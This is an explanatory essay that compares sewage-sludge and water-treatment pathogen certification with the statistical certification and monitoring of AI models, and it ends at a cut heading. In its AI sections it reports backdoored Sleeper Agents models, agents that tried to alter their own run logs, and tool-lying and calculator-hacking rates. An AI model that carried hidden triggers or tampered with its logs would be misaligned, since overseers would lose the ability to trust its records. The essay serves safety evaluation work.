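The acid may not have been the cause. Amoah, Reddy and Stenström (2017), in *Effect of reagents used during detection and quantification of Ascaris suum*, incubated clean Ascaris eggs from pigs and found 91.2% viable in sulphuric acid, 90.0% in distilled water and 87.6% in formalin, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Something else about the Haitian sample may have been responsible. Berendes and colleagues say a warmer incubator might have helped, and recommend that future studies incubate a stock of eggs alongside the samples to check the incubation.

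Other laboratory chemicals clearly do kill eggs. Amoah and colleagues found that acetoacetic acid, which some methods use to remove fat, left only 3.4% of eggs viable in distilled water. In sludge, 78% were viable after five minutes and 36% after two hours. A laboratory that didn't check for this would count eggs killed by its own chemicals as eggs killed by the treatment plant.

The result also depends on how a live egg is defined. Laboratories commonly count an egg as alive only if it contains a moving larva. *A Method for Determining Ascaris Viability* (Schmitz, Pearce-Walker and colleagues, 2016) compared this count with one that also included eggs still developing through earlier stages. In soil kept at 7°C for five days, 64% of the eggs counted as dead under the usual definition and 26% under the broader one. By day 15 the figure under the usual definition had fallen to 46%, although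 dead eggs don't recover. By day 45 the two methods no longer differed significantly. A certifier who relied on an early count under the usual definition could have greatly overestimated how many eggs were dead.

Medical reviewers have the same worry about drugs. Whenever a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

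### A thousand clean runs

If an AI model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3%. Over ten million uses, that would allow up to 30,000 failures. Stronger claims need far more runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10,000 |
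| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 1 |

These numbers are correct only if the AI model that judges the replies catches every harmful one. If it misses half of them, every number in the middle column doubles.

They also assume independent runs. A tester might run 50 scenarios 20 times each and call the result 1,000 runs. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the tester has closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 6%. A developer also can't find a failure, train it away and count reruns of the same prompts as new trials, because the model has now been fitted to them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops certificates for AI agents on multi-step tasks, warns that these certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and that a different assumption can change the certified number substantially.

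Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a certifier's mind by comparing a model with an elevated rate of harmful replies to one with half that rate. Suppose a certifier again starts with a 20% chance that the model is the worse one, and tests it on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean replies cut that chance to about 2%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they cut it only to 16%.

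Under this comparison, a test result that includes a failure can still favour the better model. The 1% model would give about five harmful replies to 520 prompts and the 0.5% model between two and three, so seeing exactly one is evidence for the 0.5% model. This only helps a certifier who already accepts a 0.5% rate, and nobody would accept that rate for the worst harms.

Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit for a benchmark. Even a clean result at that size can't halve the odds of a fault if the worse model fails less than about 14 times in a million. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other evidence.

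A more provocative test can reduce the number of clean results needed. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. One failed attack by this team would be as much evidence of soundness as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% comparison. If the team also broke 90% of sound models, its failure would provide no evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and a tester would need realistic faulty models to attack in order to measure real ones.

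### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can also sample conversations much closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted it in 1.7 replies per 100,000 and observed it in 35.2, about 20 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

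They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is still 300 cases in ten million. A tester has to extrapolate for anything rarer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each clean test came to failing. A model's reply to the same prompt varies between attempts, so a prompt that gets a refusal once might still get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it either by sampling many replies or, with less computation, from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

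They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a line to them. If p is the elicitation probability, the method assumes that among the worst prompts, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%:

| One prompt in | −ln p | p | Source |
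|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

Each step multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Even if the developer saw no harmful replies in testing, it should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a harmful reply about 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% came that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large, although in many of them both the forecast and the true value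 were tiny probabilities.

That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding where to look next but rather poor for a certificate, where the harmful errors are forecasts that are too low. The method also needs the test prompts to come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and going from 1,000 tests to ten million uses is a factor of 10,000.

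In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though they extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

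The source of the prompts may explain much of the difference. Jones and colleagues had one AI model write all the requests about a given substance from the same instructions, so the requests were probably quite alike. Real users are more varied, and a small test can easily miss a whole type of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum constructed an example using a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary attacks could not account for the optimised ones.

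They address this by training the model until the forecast fits. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and made the models safer. They caution that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, so they checked the results with measurements not used in training.

### Failures that the tests never sample

If testers know which prompts are dangerous, they can use them far more often than real users would and then adjust the results for the difference. This is importance sampling, which *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists among the newer ways to estimate rare harmful outputs. Suppose one real prompt in 100,000 is of a certain dangerous type, and the model fails on 2% of them. A few hundred prompts of that type would reveal the 2% rate, and multiplying it by the type's real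 frequency gives two such failures per ten million uses. Random sampling would need tens of millions of prompts to estimate the same rate. However, Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

The correction also requires knowing how common the dangerous prompts are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) criticizes methods that search for extreme failures because they can find a failure without giving the probability that anyone will run into it.

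None of this helps with a trigger that nobody has thought of and the sample doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that would answer harmfully to one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

In that example, a large enough random sample would find the fault. But no sample is large enough if the tests exclude the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* models, for example, inserted security holes when the prompt was dated 2024 but not when it was dated 2023. A million clean tests dated 2023 would correctly put the failure rate for 2023 prompts below three in a million, but they would be no better than ten such tests for estimating the failure rate for 2024 prompts.

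Sampling a compost heap in only one place has the same effect. From four weeks on, no sample from the centre of a Haitian bin contained viable eggs, but the last live egg came from a cooler corner. A laboratory that sampled only the centre could have examined thousands of eggs without finding it.

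## Carrying a test result to full-scale use

Even a laboratory that examines enough eggs learns only about the sludge in its own vessel. The certificate covers the output of a plant that may treat thousands of times as much sludge and has pumps, corners and cold spots that the vessel doesn't. Seeding the plant itself with eggs is expensive and risky, so applicants need another way to show that the laboratory result applies to the plant.

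### From the bench to the plant

EPA's alternative uses a hardy organism that already lives in the sludge, such as *Clostridium perfringens* or aerobic endospores (the dormant, tough-walled form of certain bacteria). In the laboratory, the applicant counts both this organism and the added eggs to learn how much the egg count falls when the native organism's count falls by a given amount. In the plant, the applicant counts only the native organism and uses that relation to work out what would have happened to eggs.

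Suppose that eggs fall by two log in the laboratory for every one-log drop in endospores. If a full-scale plant then reduces endospores by 1.1 log, the applicant can argue that it would reduce eggs by about 2.2 log, which is above the two log that EPA requires. The applicant can do the same for enteric viruses, using reoviruses or somatic bacteriophages as the surrogate. If the raw sludge naturally contains enough eggs and viruses, the applicant can skip the surrogates and count the pathogens directly at both scales.

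EPA says it cannot currently name a surrogate that works in all cases. Native organisms are common in some towns' sludge and scarce in others', and the relation between two organisms changes with the treatment, as it did between the Ethiopian toilet waste and the Atlanta biosolids. Applicants must therefore support their choice of surrogate with data from the same sludge and the same process. EPA also encourages them to count extra bacteria such as *Enterococcus*, partly because the agency is still collecting evidence on which organisms could serve as surrogates at full scale.

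If an applicant does every experiment in the laboratory, the committee will recommend approval only at laboratory scale. For full-scale approval, the applicant has to show that the plant reliably kills the microbes and maintains the conditions that kill them, such as temperature, time and pH. The conditions matter because the relation between eggs and endospores holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. A plant that killed its endospores mainly with ammonia could match the laboratory's endospore count and still have a very different effect on eggs.

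### Uneven doses of ultraviolet light

A plant can also treat some of its material much less than the rest. Drinking-water engineers have studied this problem closely in ultraviolet (UV) reactors, where water flows past lamps whose light damages microbes' genetic material so that they can't reproduce. The dose is the intensity of the light multiplied by the exposure time, measured in millijoules per square centimetre. A microbe that passes close to a lamp gets a higher dose than one that moves quickly along the wall.

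No instrument can measure those doses directly, because a sensor measures the light at only one point and UV leaves no residue in the water as chlorine does. EPA's *Ultraviolet (UV) Treatment Toolkit* (2022) describes how testers use microbes instead. They expose a harmless organism to known doses in the laboratory and plot a curve of dose against log reduction. Then they inject the same organism into a full-size reactor, measure the log reduction, and use the curve to find the single uniform dose that would have produced it, called the reduction equivalent dose (RED).

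This can go wrong, for example, in a hypothetical reactor that gives 90% of the water a dose of 60 and the other 10% a dose of 10. The testers use a hardy virus that falls by one log for every 20 units of dose, but the certificate covers a parasite that falls by one log for every 4 units.

| | Test virus | Parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Share surviving in the well-treated 90% | 0.1% | Practically none |
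| Share surviving in the poorly treated 10% | 32% | 0.32% |
| Share surviving overall | 3.3% | 0.032% |
| Log reduction | 1.49 | 3.5 |
| Equivalent uniform dose | About 30 | 14 |

The testers see only the 1.49 log reduction in the virus, which corresponds to a uniform dose of about 30. That uniform dose would reduce the parasite by 7.4 log. The actual reduction is 3.5 log, so nearly 9,000 times as many parasites survive as the testers would predict.

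Nearly all the survivors of both kinds come from the poorly treated tenth of the water. Only a tenth of the organisms started in that water, so the overall result for each kind shows one log more reduction than the treatment achieved there. On the laboratory curve, that extra log corresponds to 20 units of dose for the virus but only 4 for the parasite. Adding the 10 units that this water received gives apparent doses of 30 and 14.

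The ordering argument still holds because the virus is hardier than the parasite, so a certifier could correctly claim that the parasite had fallen by at least 1.49 log. The mistake is to convert the virus result into a dose and then use that dose to claim a much larger reduction in another organism.

Testing with the virus also wouldn't distinguish a good reactor from a bad one here. A reactor that gave all its water a dose of 30 would cut the virus by 1.5 log, almost the same as the uneven reactor, but would cut the parasite by 7.5 log. Lawryshyn and Scheible (2004) made this argument in *UV Reactor Validation* about MS2, a bacteria-infecting virus that many testers use. They warned that MS2 may fail to reveal a poor reactor at the low doses that plants use against *E. coli* in wastewater. EPA's *Ultraviolet Disinfection Guidance Manual* (2006) lists a dose of 16 for the first log of MS2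 and 3 for the first log of *E. coli*, so their sensitivities differ by about as much as those in the invented example. Lawryshyn and Scheible recommend testing with native organisms or with surrogates of similar sensitivity.

Uneven treatment would make the sludge method unreliable too. Suppose a tenth of the sludge passes through the plant untreated, and the rest gets enough heat to cut endospores by 1.5 log and eggs by three. Across all the sludge, endospores fall by 0.89 log. In the laboratory, eggs fall by two log for each log of endospores, so the predicted fall in eggs is about 1.8 log, but the real fall is only one log. No organism can fall by more than one log if a tenth of the material gets no treatment.

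### Correcting the dose

Regulators deal with the error by dividing the measured dose by a validation factor:

validated dose = RED ÷ validation factor

validation factor = RED bias factor × (1 + uncertainty in % ÷ 100)

The bias factor accounts for the difference in sensitivity between the test organism and the pathogen, and the uncertainty term covers measurement error. In the hypothetical reactor, the bias factor is 30 ÷ 14, or about 2.1. With an uncertainty of 20%, the validation factor is about 2.6 and the validated dose is about 11.7.

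To get credit for a four-log reduction in *Cryptosporidium*, a plant needs a validated dose of 22. Three log requires 12, and two and a half requires 8.5. The uncorrected dose of 30 would therefore earn four log of credit, while the corrected dose earns two and a half. If *Cryptosporidium* behaved like the invented parasite, the true reduction would be 3.5 log, so the uncorrected credit would be too high and the corrected credit would be on the safe side.

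Testers don't know how the doses are spread in a real reactor, so they can't calculate the bias this way. EPA recommends setting one bias factor for each site, based on the reduction the plant's operators want to claim and the lowest share of UV light its water is likely to let through. Alternatively, testers can use two organisms, one hardier than the pathogen and one more fragile, plot the equivalent dose for each against its sensitivity, and draw a straight line between the two points. They then read the pathogen's dose off the line and set the bias factor to one.

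In the invented reactor, an organism that needed only 2 units per log would fall by 6 log, an equivalent dose of 12. A line from that point to the virus's gives the parasite a dose of about 14, and so a reduction of 3.5 log, which is the true value. *New Validation Methods Account for RED Bias with Wastewater UV Reactors* (Wright, Wade and colleagues, 2009) describes two related methods, calibrated in a real wastewater reactor with MS2 and a more sensitive virus called T1. Both methods accurately predicted the reduction in a third virus and in two groups of coliforms. EPA cautions, though, that bracketing has no standard protocol and that testing organisations do it differently.

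Testers also try to make the trial at least as hard as ordinary service. They may add coffee to the water to block some of the light, and they dim the lamps or fit old ones. They put the brightest lamps nearest to the sensors, because if the dimmest were there, a reading that meant an adequate dose in the trial could mean too low a dose at the plant. If the trial takes place away from the plant, the plant's pipes must not produce a flow that lowers the dose, since a bend near the inlet can change how the water moves past the lamps.

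### Predicting an AI model's behaviour in use

An AI developer has a similar problem when a test uses a few thousand prompts and the model will answer millions. To carry the result over, someone has to measure bad behaviour in the test and in real use, and find a relation between the two.

Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. They compared their simulation, based on old ChatGPT conversations, with a more traditional test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In its system card for the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a line for each kind of bad reply, using three earlier models whose behaviour in use they already knew:

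log (rate in use) = α × log (failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

This is close to EPA's method of counting a surrogate and eggs side by side and then relying on the surrogate alone. But it used little data, with only three models per line. The table gives some of the predictions and results, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Predicted from difficult prompts | Predicted by simulation | Observed in use |
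|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | No such test | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | No such test | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation came closer than the difficult prompts for six of the nine kinds of content that both covered. Its best result was probably on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Its worst miss was on calculator hacking, where it predicted a fall from the previous model's rate of 11.0 and the rate instead more than tripled.

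No single factor would have converted failure rates on the difficult prompts into failure rates in use. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the difficult prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, yet in use, bad replies about sexual content were eight times as common as bad replies about violence. It failed on none of the difficult prompts about extremism or non-violent crime, but it gave bad replies about both in use.

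A release decision may only require knowing whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues checked this across three releases, counting only the 13 cases in which the rate in use changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model had ever failed the test, so it couldn't register a change. Excluding those three cases narrows the simulation's advantage to nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

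Before they saw the results, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would behave like the old one. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat the simpler forecast in eight of the 11 cases where behaviour had changed a lot. Forecasts matter most in those cases, but a certifier can't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

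To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own period of use. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in use, so any gap had to come from the simulation. Without these gaps, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of about 20. The simulation had generated replies with different software from the real product's, which the team has since fixed. This is like finding faulty pipes at the test site, and it is more encouraging than finding that users had started asking for different things.

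What users ask for also matters. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. The researchers now think the most recent conversations would give better forecasts than those from the longer period they used.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. Readers also need to know which system a forecast describes. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecasts rates for the model alone and expects lower rates in the product, where other safeguards apply.

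### Old conversations and new uses

Outside evaluators can't see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used about 100,000 public WildChat conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested in this way, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were old and about two-thirds contained no more than two user messages.

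The predictions were much worse for agentic behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six agentic categories. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which are agentic, so it may depend on how they calculated it. A second measure of error was also significantly worse for the agentic categories, and short chats are unlikely to reveal failures that occur in long tasks.

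An agent is hard to simulate because its next step depends on what its tools return. Using live systems would be risky, so Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent, Codex. At first, a judge model given a real and a simulated record side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original record, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

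Predicting the right rates of misbehaviour is stronger evidence for a simulation than looking real to a judge. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates were similar to the real ones, but that doesn't test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI has nevertheless begun to use the method as evidence about new releases. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, the previous model. This compares the two models only on OpenAI's own work, and customers may give Astra quite different tasks.

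The chance of a failure also grows with the length of a task. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 replies, independently each time. A task that takes 500 replies then has about a 5% chance of at least one failure. If 100 agents each produce 500 replies on a shared project, at least one failure is almost certain.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful when agents work together, since one agent's mistake becomes part of another's instructions. Replaying old conversations can't capture this, because the new model writes only one reply to a fixed set of earlier messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but those were conversations with people rather than between agents. A relation measured on single replies is like an approval at laboratory scale, so a developer would need to test agents working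 together before certifying them as a team.

The main comparison included only "Thinking" models from the GPT-5 series, which reason at length before they answer. Its results don't establish that the same relation would hold for a much smaller model or for one that answers immediately.

### What an average leaves out

The published rates are averages over all the sampled conversations, with no separate results for each language, so they can hide a high failure rate among some users. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply per 100,000 in the languages that make up 90% of its use, and 100 per 100,000 in the rest. The average is 10.9 per 100,000, and the less-used languages account for 92% of the failures. If their share of use doubles after release, the average rises to 20.8 per 100,000 without any change in the model.

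This resembles the invented reactor, where nearly all the surviving parasites came from a tenth of the water. But the water mixes, so everyone who drinks it shares the risk, whereas a person who always writes in a poorly covered language faces the higher rate every time.

Some uses may not appear in the sample. For the ChatGPT comparison, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. They had good reasons for this, including privacy, but the measured rates are weak evidence about the excluded uses. A developer that certified those uses from this sample would be like a water plant that certified water that had bypassed its reactor.

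A correction like the validation factor would need an estimate of how uneven the coverage is. Bracketing estimates this using two organisms of known sensitivity, and an AI tester might try something similar with two sets of prompts, one easier to pass than the other. That would require a common scale of difficulty, but Stewart and colleagues found that even refusal on one benchmark needed at least two scales.

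Measuring the groups separately is simpler. To show with 95% confidence that harmful replies in the smaller group are rarer than 10 per 100,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean replies from that group. If the group accounts for a tenth of all conversations, a random sample would need about 300,000 replies to include that many. The tester can avoid the larger sample by sampling the group directly, but only if they know the group exists.

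## Monitoring after the certificate is issued

A full-scale trial covers only the weeks it runs, but the plant may then operate for another twenty years, with new staff, worn pumps and some cold winters. The certificate is worth little unless somebody can tell whether the plant still performs as it did in the trial.

American operators log the conditions that kill pathogens, mainly temperature and time, and the claim about worm eggs depends on this log. They also record counts of faecal coliforms or *Salmonella*, which only indicate that something may have gone wrong. The current federal rule, eCFR's *§ 503.32 Pathogens*, requires both a specified treatment and a bacterial limit in every route to Class A that relies on a defined process.

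EPA's *Control of Pathogens and Vector Attraction in Sewage Sludge* (2003), a manual for people who treat or regulate sludge, describes the bacterial count as a check for growth after treatment. A few *Salmonella* can multiply quickly in treated sludge if it is still moist and full of food and the treatment has killed the harmless bacteria that would compete for that food. Roundworm eggs can't multiply outside a host, so an operator who kept the sludge hot enough for long enough has no reason to keep counting them.

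The two records also differ in frequency. A plant that produces less than 290 dry tonnes of sludge a year has to test for bacteria only once a year. Even the largest plants have to test only monthly, whereas a temperature probe can take a reading every minute.

A failed coliform count doesn't show that eggs survived. EPA describes anecdotal reports of composting plants that fail the coliform limit even though their compost has no detectable *Salmonella*. In poorly composted sludge, surviving coliforms can multiply once the pile cools. Lime can have the same effect, because it destroys *Salmonella* but leaves some coliforms alive.

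When a sample fails, the operator must find out what happened. Later compost counts as Class B until a new sample passes, and EPA suggests checking the laboratory's work and tracing where earlier batches went. The start of the problem is hard to date because the last passing result may be three months old. EPA recommends keeping sampled material on site until the results arrive, usually about two weeks later.

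### Time and temperature

According to the text of the regulation on FindLaw, compost in a closed vessel or an aerated pile must stay at 55°C or higher for three days. Compost in a windrow, a long open heap that machines turn, must stay at 55°C or higher for 15 days, with at least five turnings in that time.

The outside of a windrow is cooler than the inside. New Hampshire's version of the rule, in N.H. Admin. Code's *Pathogen Reduction Requirements*, requires operators to turn the exterior into the interior so that all of the material gets hot. If a fifth of the heap were too cool at any moment and operators never turned it, the eggs in that fifth could all survive, which would limit the reduction across the whole heap to about 0.7 log.

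Five turnings divide the 15 days into six periods of two and a half days. If each turning mixed the heap perfectly, only about 0.16% of the material would spend fewer than two periods in the hot part. Even if every egg in that 0.16% survived, the heap could still achieve a 2.8 log reduction. This figure is optimistic because real machines mix less thoroughly.

For other heat treatments, the rule uses a formula that lets operators trade time against temperature. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prints this version for sludge with at least 7% solids:

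D = 131,700,000 ÷ 10^(0.14t)

D is the time in days and t is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 55°C, 0.14t is 7.7, and 10^7.7 is about 50.1 million, so the required time is 131.7 million ÷ 50.1 million, or about 2.6 days.

| Temperature | Time required |
|---|---|
| 50°C | 13.2 days |
| 51°C | 9.5 days |
| 55°C | 2.6 days |
| 58°C | 1.0 day |
| 60°C | 12.6 hours |
| 70°C | 30 minutes |

Each 1°C drop in temperature multiplies the required time by 10^0.14, or about 1.38. The last row matches the separate rule for pasteurising sludge, which also requires 70°C for 30 minutes. EPA notes that its requirements are similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's for eggnog, which flows much like liquid sludge.

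Thinner sludge treated for at least 30 minutes has a more lenient formula, with a numerator of 50,070,000, which allows the same times at temperatures three degrees lower. EPA is stricter with thick sludge because the sludge's internal structure hinders mixing, so parts of it can stay cool while the rest heats up.

EPA did not intend the formula for composting, which has its own rule. But the two nearly agree at 55°C, where the composting rule for vessels and aerated piles requires three days and the formula requires 2.6. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much longer a cool corner needs.

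### The coldest spot

In the Haitian compost bins, the centres stayed at 58°C or above, but the highest corner reading was 51°C, and the last live egg came from a corner. By the formula, the centre needed one day and the corner needed nine and a half days. An operator with a single probe in the middle could have declared the bin finished after three days, less than a third of the time the corner needed.

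Averaging several probes doesn't solve this. If half of a heap is at 60°C and the other half at 50°C, the average is 55°C, which requires 2.6 days. But the cooler half needs 13.2 days, so after 2.6 days it has had only a fifth of the necessary time. The hotter half has had five times what it needed, but its extra heat doesn't kill the eggs in the cooler half.

Waiting longer isn't always an option either, because the formula applies only at 50°C and above. EPA considers the data for lower temperatures uncertain. If a corner of the heap stays at 48°C, the operator can't calculate how many extra days would be enough, and has to turn the heap, insulate it or find other evidence.

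EPA requires every particle of sludge heat-treated under the formula to get the required time at the required temperature. For composting, it wants temperature readings from many points, though it sometimes accepts readings from a representative or reasonable worst-case area. *Sanitary Assurance at Biosolids Composting Facilities* applies the every-particle standard to aerated piles but concedes that some pathogens may survive high temperatures.

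In a continuous-flow tank, some sludge can take a short cut from the inlet to the outlet and leave before it has been treated for the required time, even if the whole tank is at the right temperature. EPA recommends checking for this with a tracer. An operator can prevent short cuts by treating sludge in batches, or reduce them by using several tanks in series.

### Defined treatment against product testing

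A plant with no approved treatment can get its sludge certified by testing it for eggs and viruses, but EPA discourages this. EPA's Pathogen Equivalency Committee thinks a defined treatment gives "better and more consistent protective value" than microbial testing without one. The committee rates confidence in the product as very high once a new process has passed its review. When a plant relies on product testing instead, the committee says confidence depends on how consistent the process is and how representative the samples are.

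The committee's reasons are good, though they call for some caution because it is comparing its own approval route with an alternative. Egg tests take four weeks and virus tests two weeks or longer, and a clean result covers only the material sampled. Heat that kills *Ascaris* eggs should also kill less hardy organisms that nobody has thought to test for.

A defined treatment is only as reliable as the trials behind it and the instruments that monitor it. If a faulty probe reads too high in a cold heap, the temperature log will meet the standard even though many parasite eggs are still alive. A bacterial count might reveal the mistake, so it is worth keeping both records.

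### Milwaukee, 1993

Milwaukee had both kinds of record for its drinking water in the spring of 1993, when *Cryptosporidium* passed through one of the city's two treatment plants. Investigators estimated from a telephone survey that about 403,000 people fell ill. Some of those counted probably had diarrhoea for other reasons, but the outbreak was very large on any estimate.

Samples of treated water tested negative for coliforms throughout, because chlorine kills coliforms easily. But chlorine hardly affects *Cryptosporidium*, which leaves the body in a tough-walled form called an oocyst. Such plants had to remove the oocysts physically, by clumping small particles together and filtering them out.

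The turbidity record did show a problem. Turbidity is the cloudiness of water, measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU) from the light that particles scatter. It is a process measure for filtration, as temperature is for composting, but it doesn't count oocysts. The treated water at the southern plant had normally stayed below about 0.25 NTU, but it became cloudier from around 21 March and reached 1.7 NTU on 28 and 30 March.

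The water still met the standards in force, so the readings did not trigger a shutdown. State health officials learned of the outbreak on 5 April, after widespread absences among hospital staff, teachers and students. The city told people to boil their water on 7 April and closed the plant two days later.

EPA responded mainly by tightening the process conditions. A 1998 rule required large filtration plants to keep turbidity at or below 0.3 NTU in 95% of each month's measurements, down from 0.5 under an earlier federal rule, and lowered the maximum from 5 NTU to 1. Plants also had to monitor each filter continuously, because a failing filter can go unnoticed when its water mixes with clean water from the others. The rule set a target of two-log (99%) removal for *Cryptosporidium* itself. A 2006 rule made plants test their source water for the parasite and add treatment, such as ultraviolet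 light, if they found too much.

The Milwaukee outbreak strongly supports using process measures rather than indicator counts, but it also shows that a process measure may not prompt timely action. The instrument detected the change about two weeks before anyone acted, and the limit was too loose for the reading to count as a failure.

### Training records and internal activity

AI developers also need to monitor models in use. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. An earlier AISI page, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating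 incidents afterwards.

A compost probe is useful because researchers have measured how its readings relate to egg survival, and because the eggs can't influence the readings. Measurements with both properties are hard to find in AI.

Training records are the closest in form to a temperature log. A developer can log what data a model learned from, which answers were rewarded and how long each stage lasted. Both kinds of record describe the treatment, not the behaviour of the thing treated. The developer has to protect the training records. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to alter the logs of their own runs.

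There is some evidence that training conditions predict properties that matter for safety. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how easily a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their first stage of training were also better at solving problems without writing out the steps. Training a model with rewards (reinforcement learning) or on text produced by other models could increase its control over what its written reasoning contains.

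A certifier could use training records to judge how far to trust a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, but the records don't show whether the model has a hidden fault. The training logs of the *Sleeper Agents* models would have listed all the right safety training, yet the models kept their planted behaviour.

Developers might instead inspect activations, the numbers a network computes internally. This is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI says a monitor could examine activations, among other things, although its safety arguments have so far also relied on written reasoning.

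The evidence from auditing games is mixed. The three teams that found the objective hidden by Marks and colleagues had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, so it isn't clear which helped. In *AuditBench*, the honesty adjustments were a hindrance. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Certifiers have no accepted reading of a model's activations equivalent to 55°C in sanitation.

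### Written reasoning

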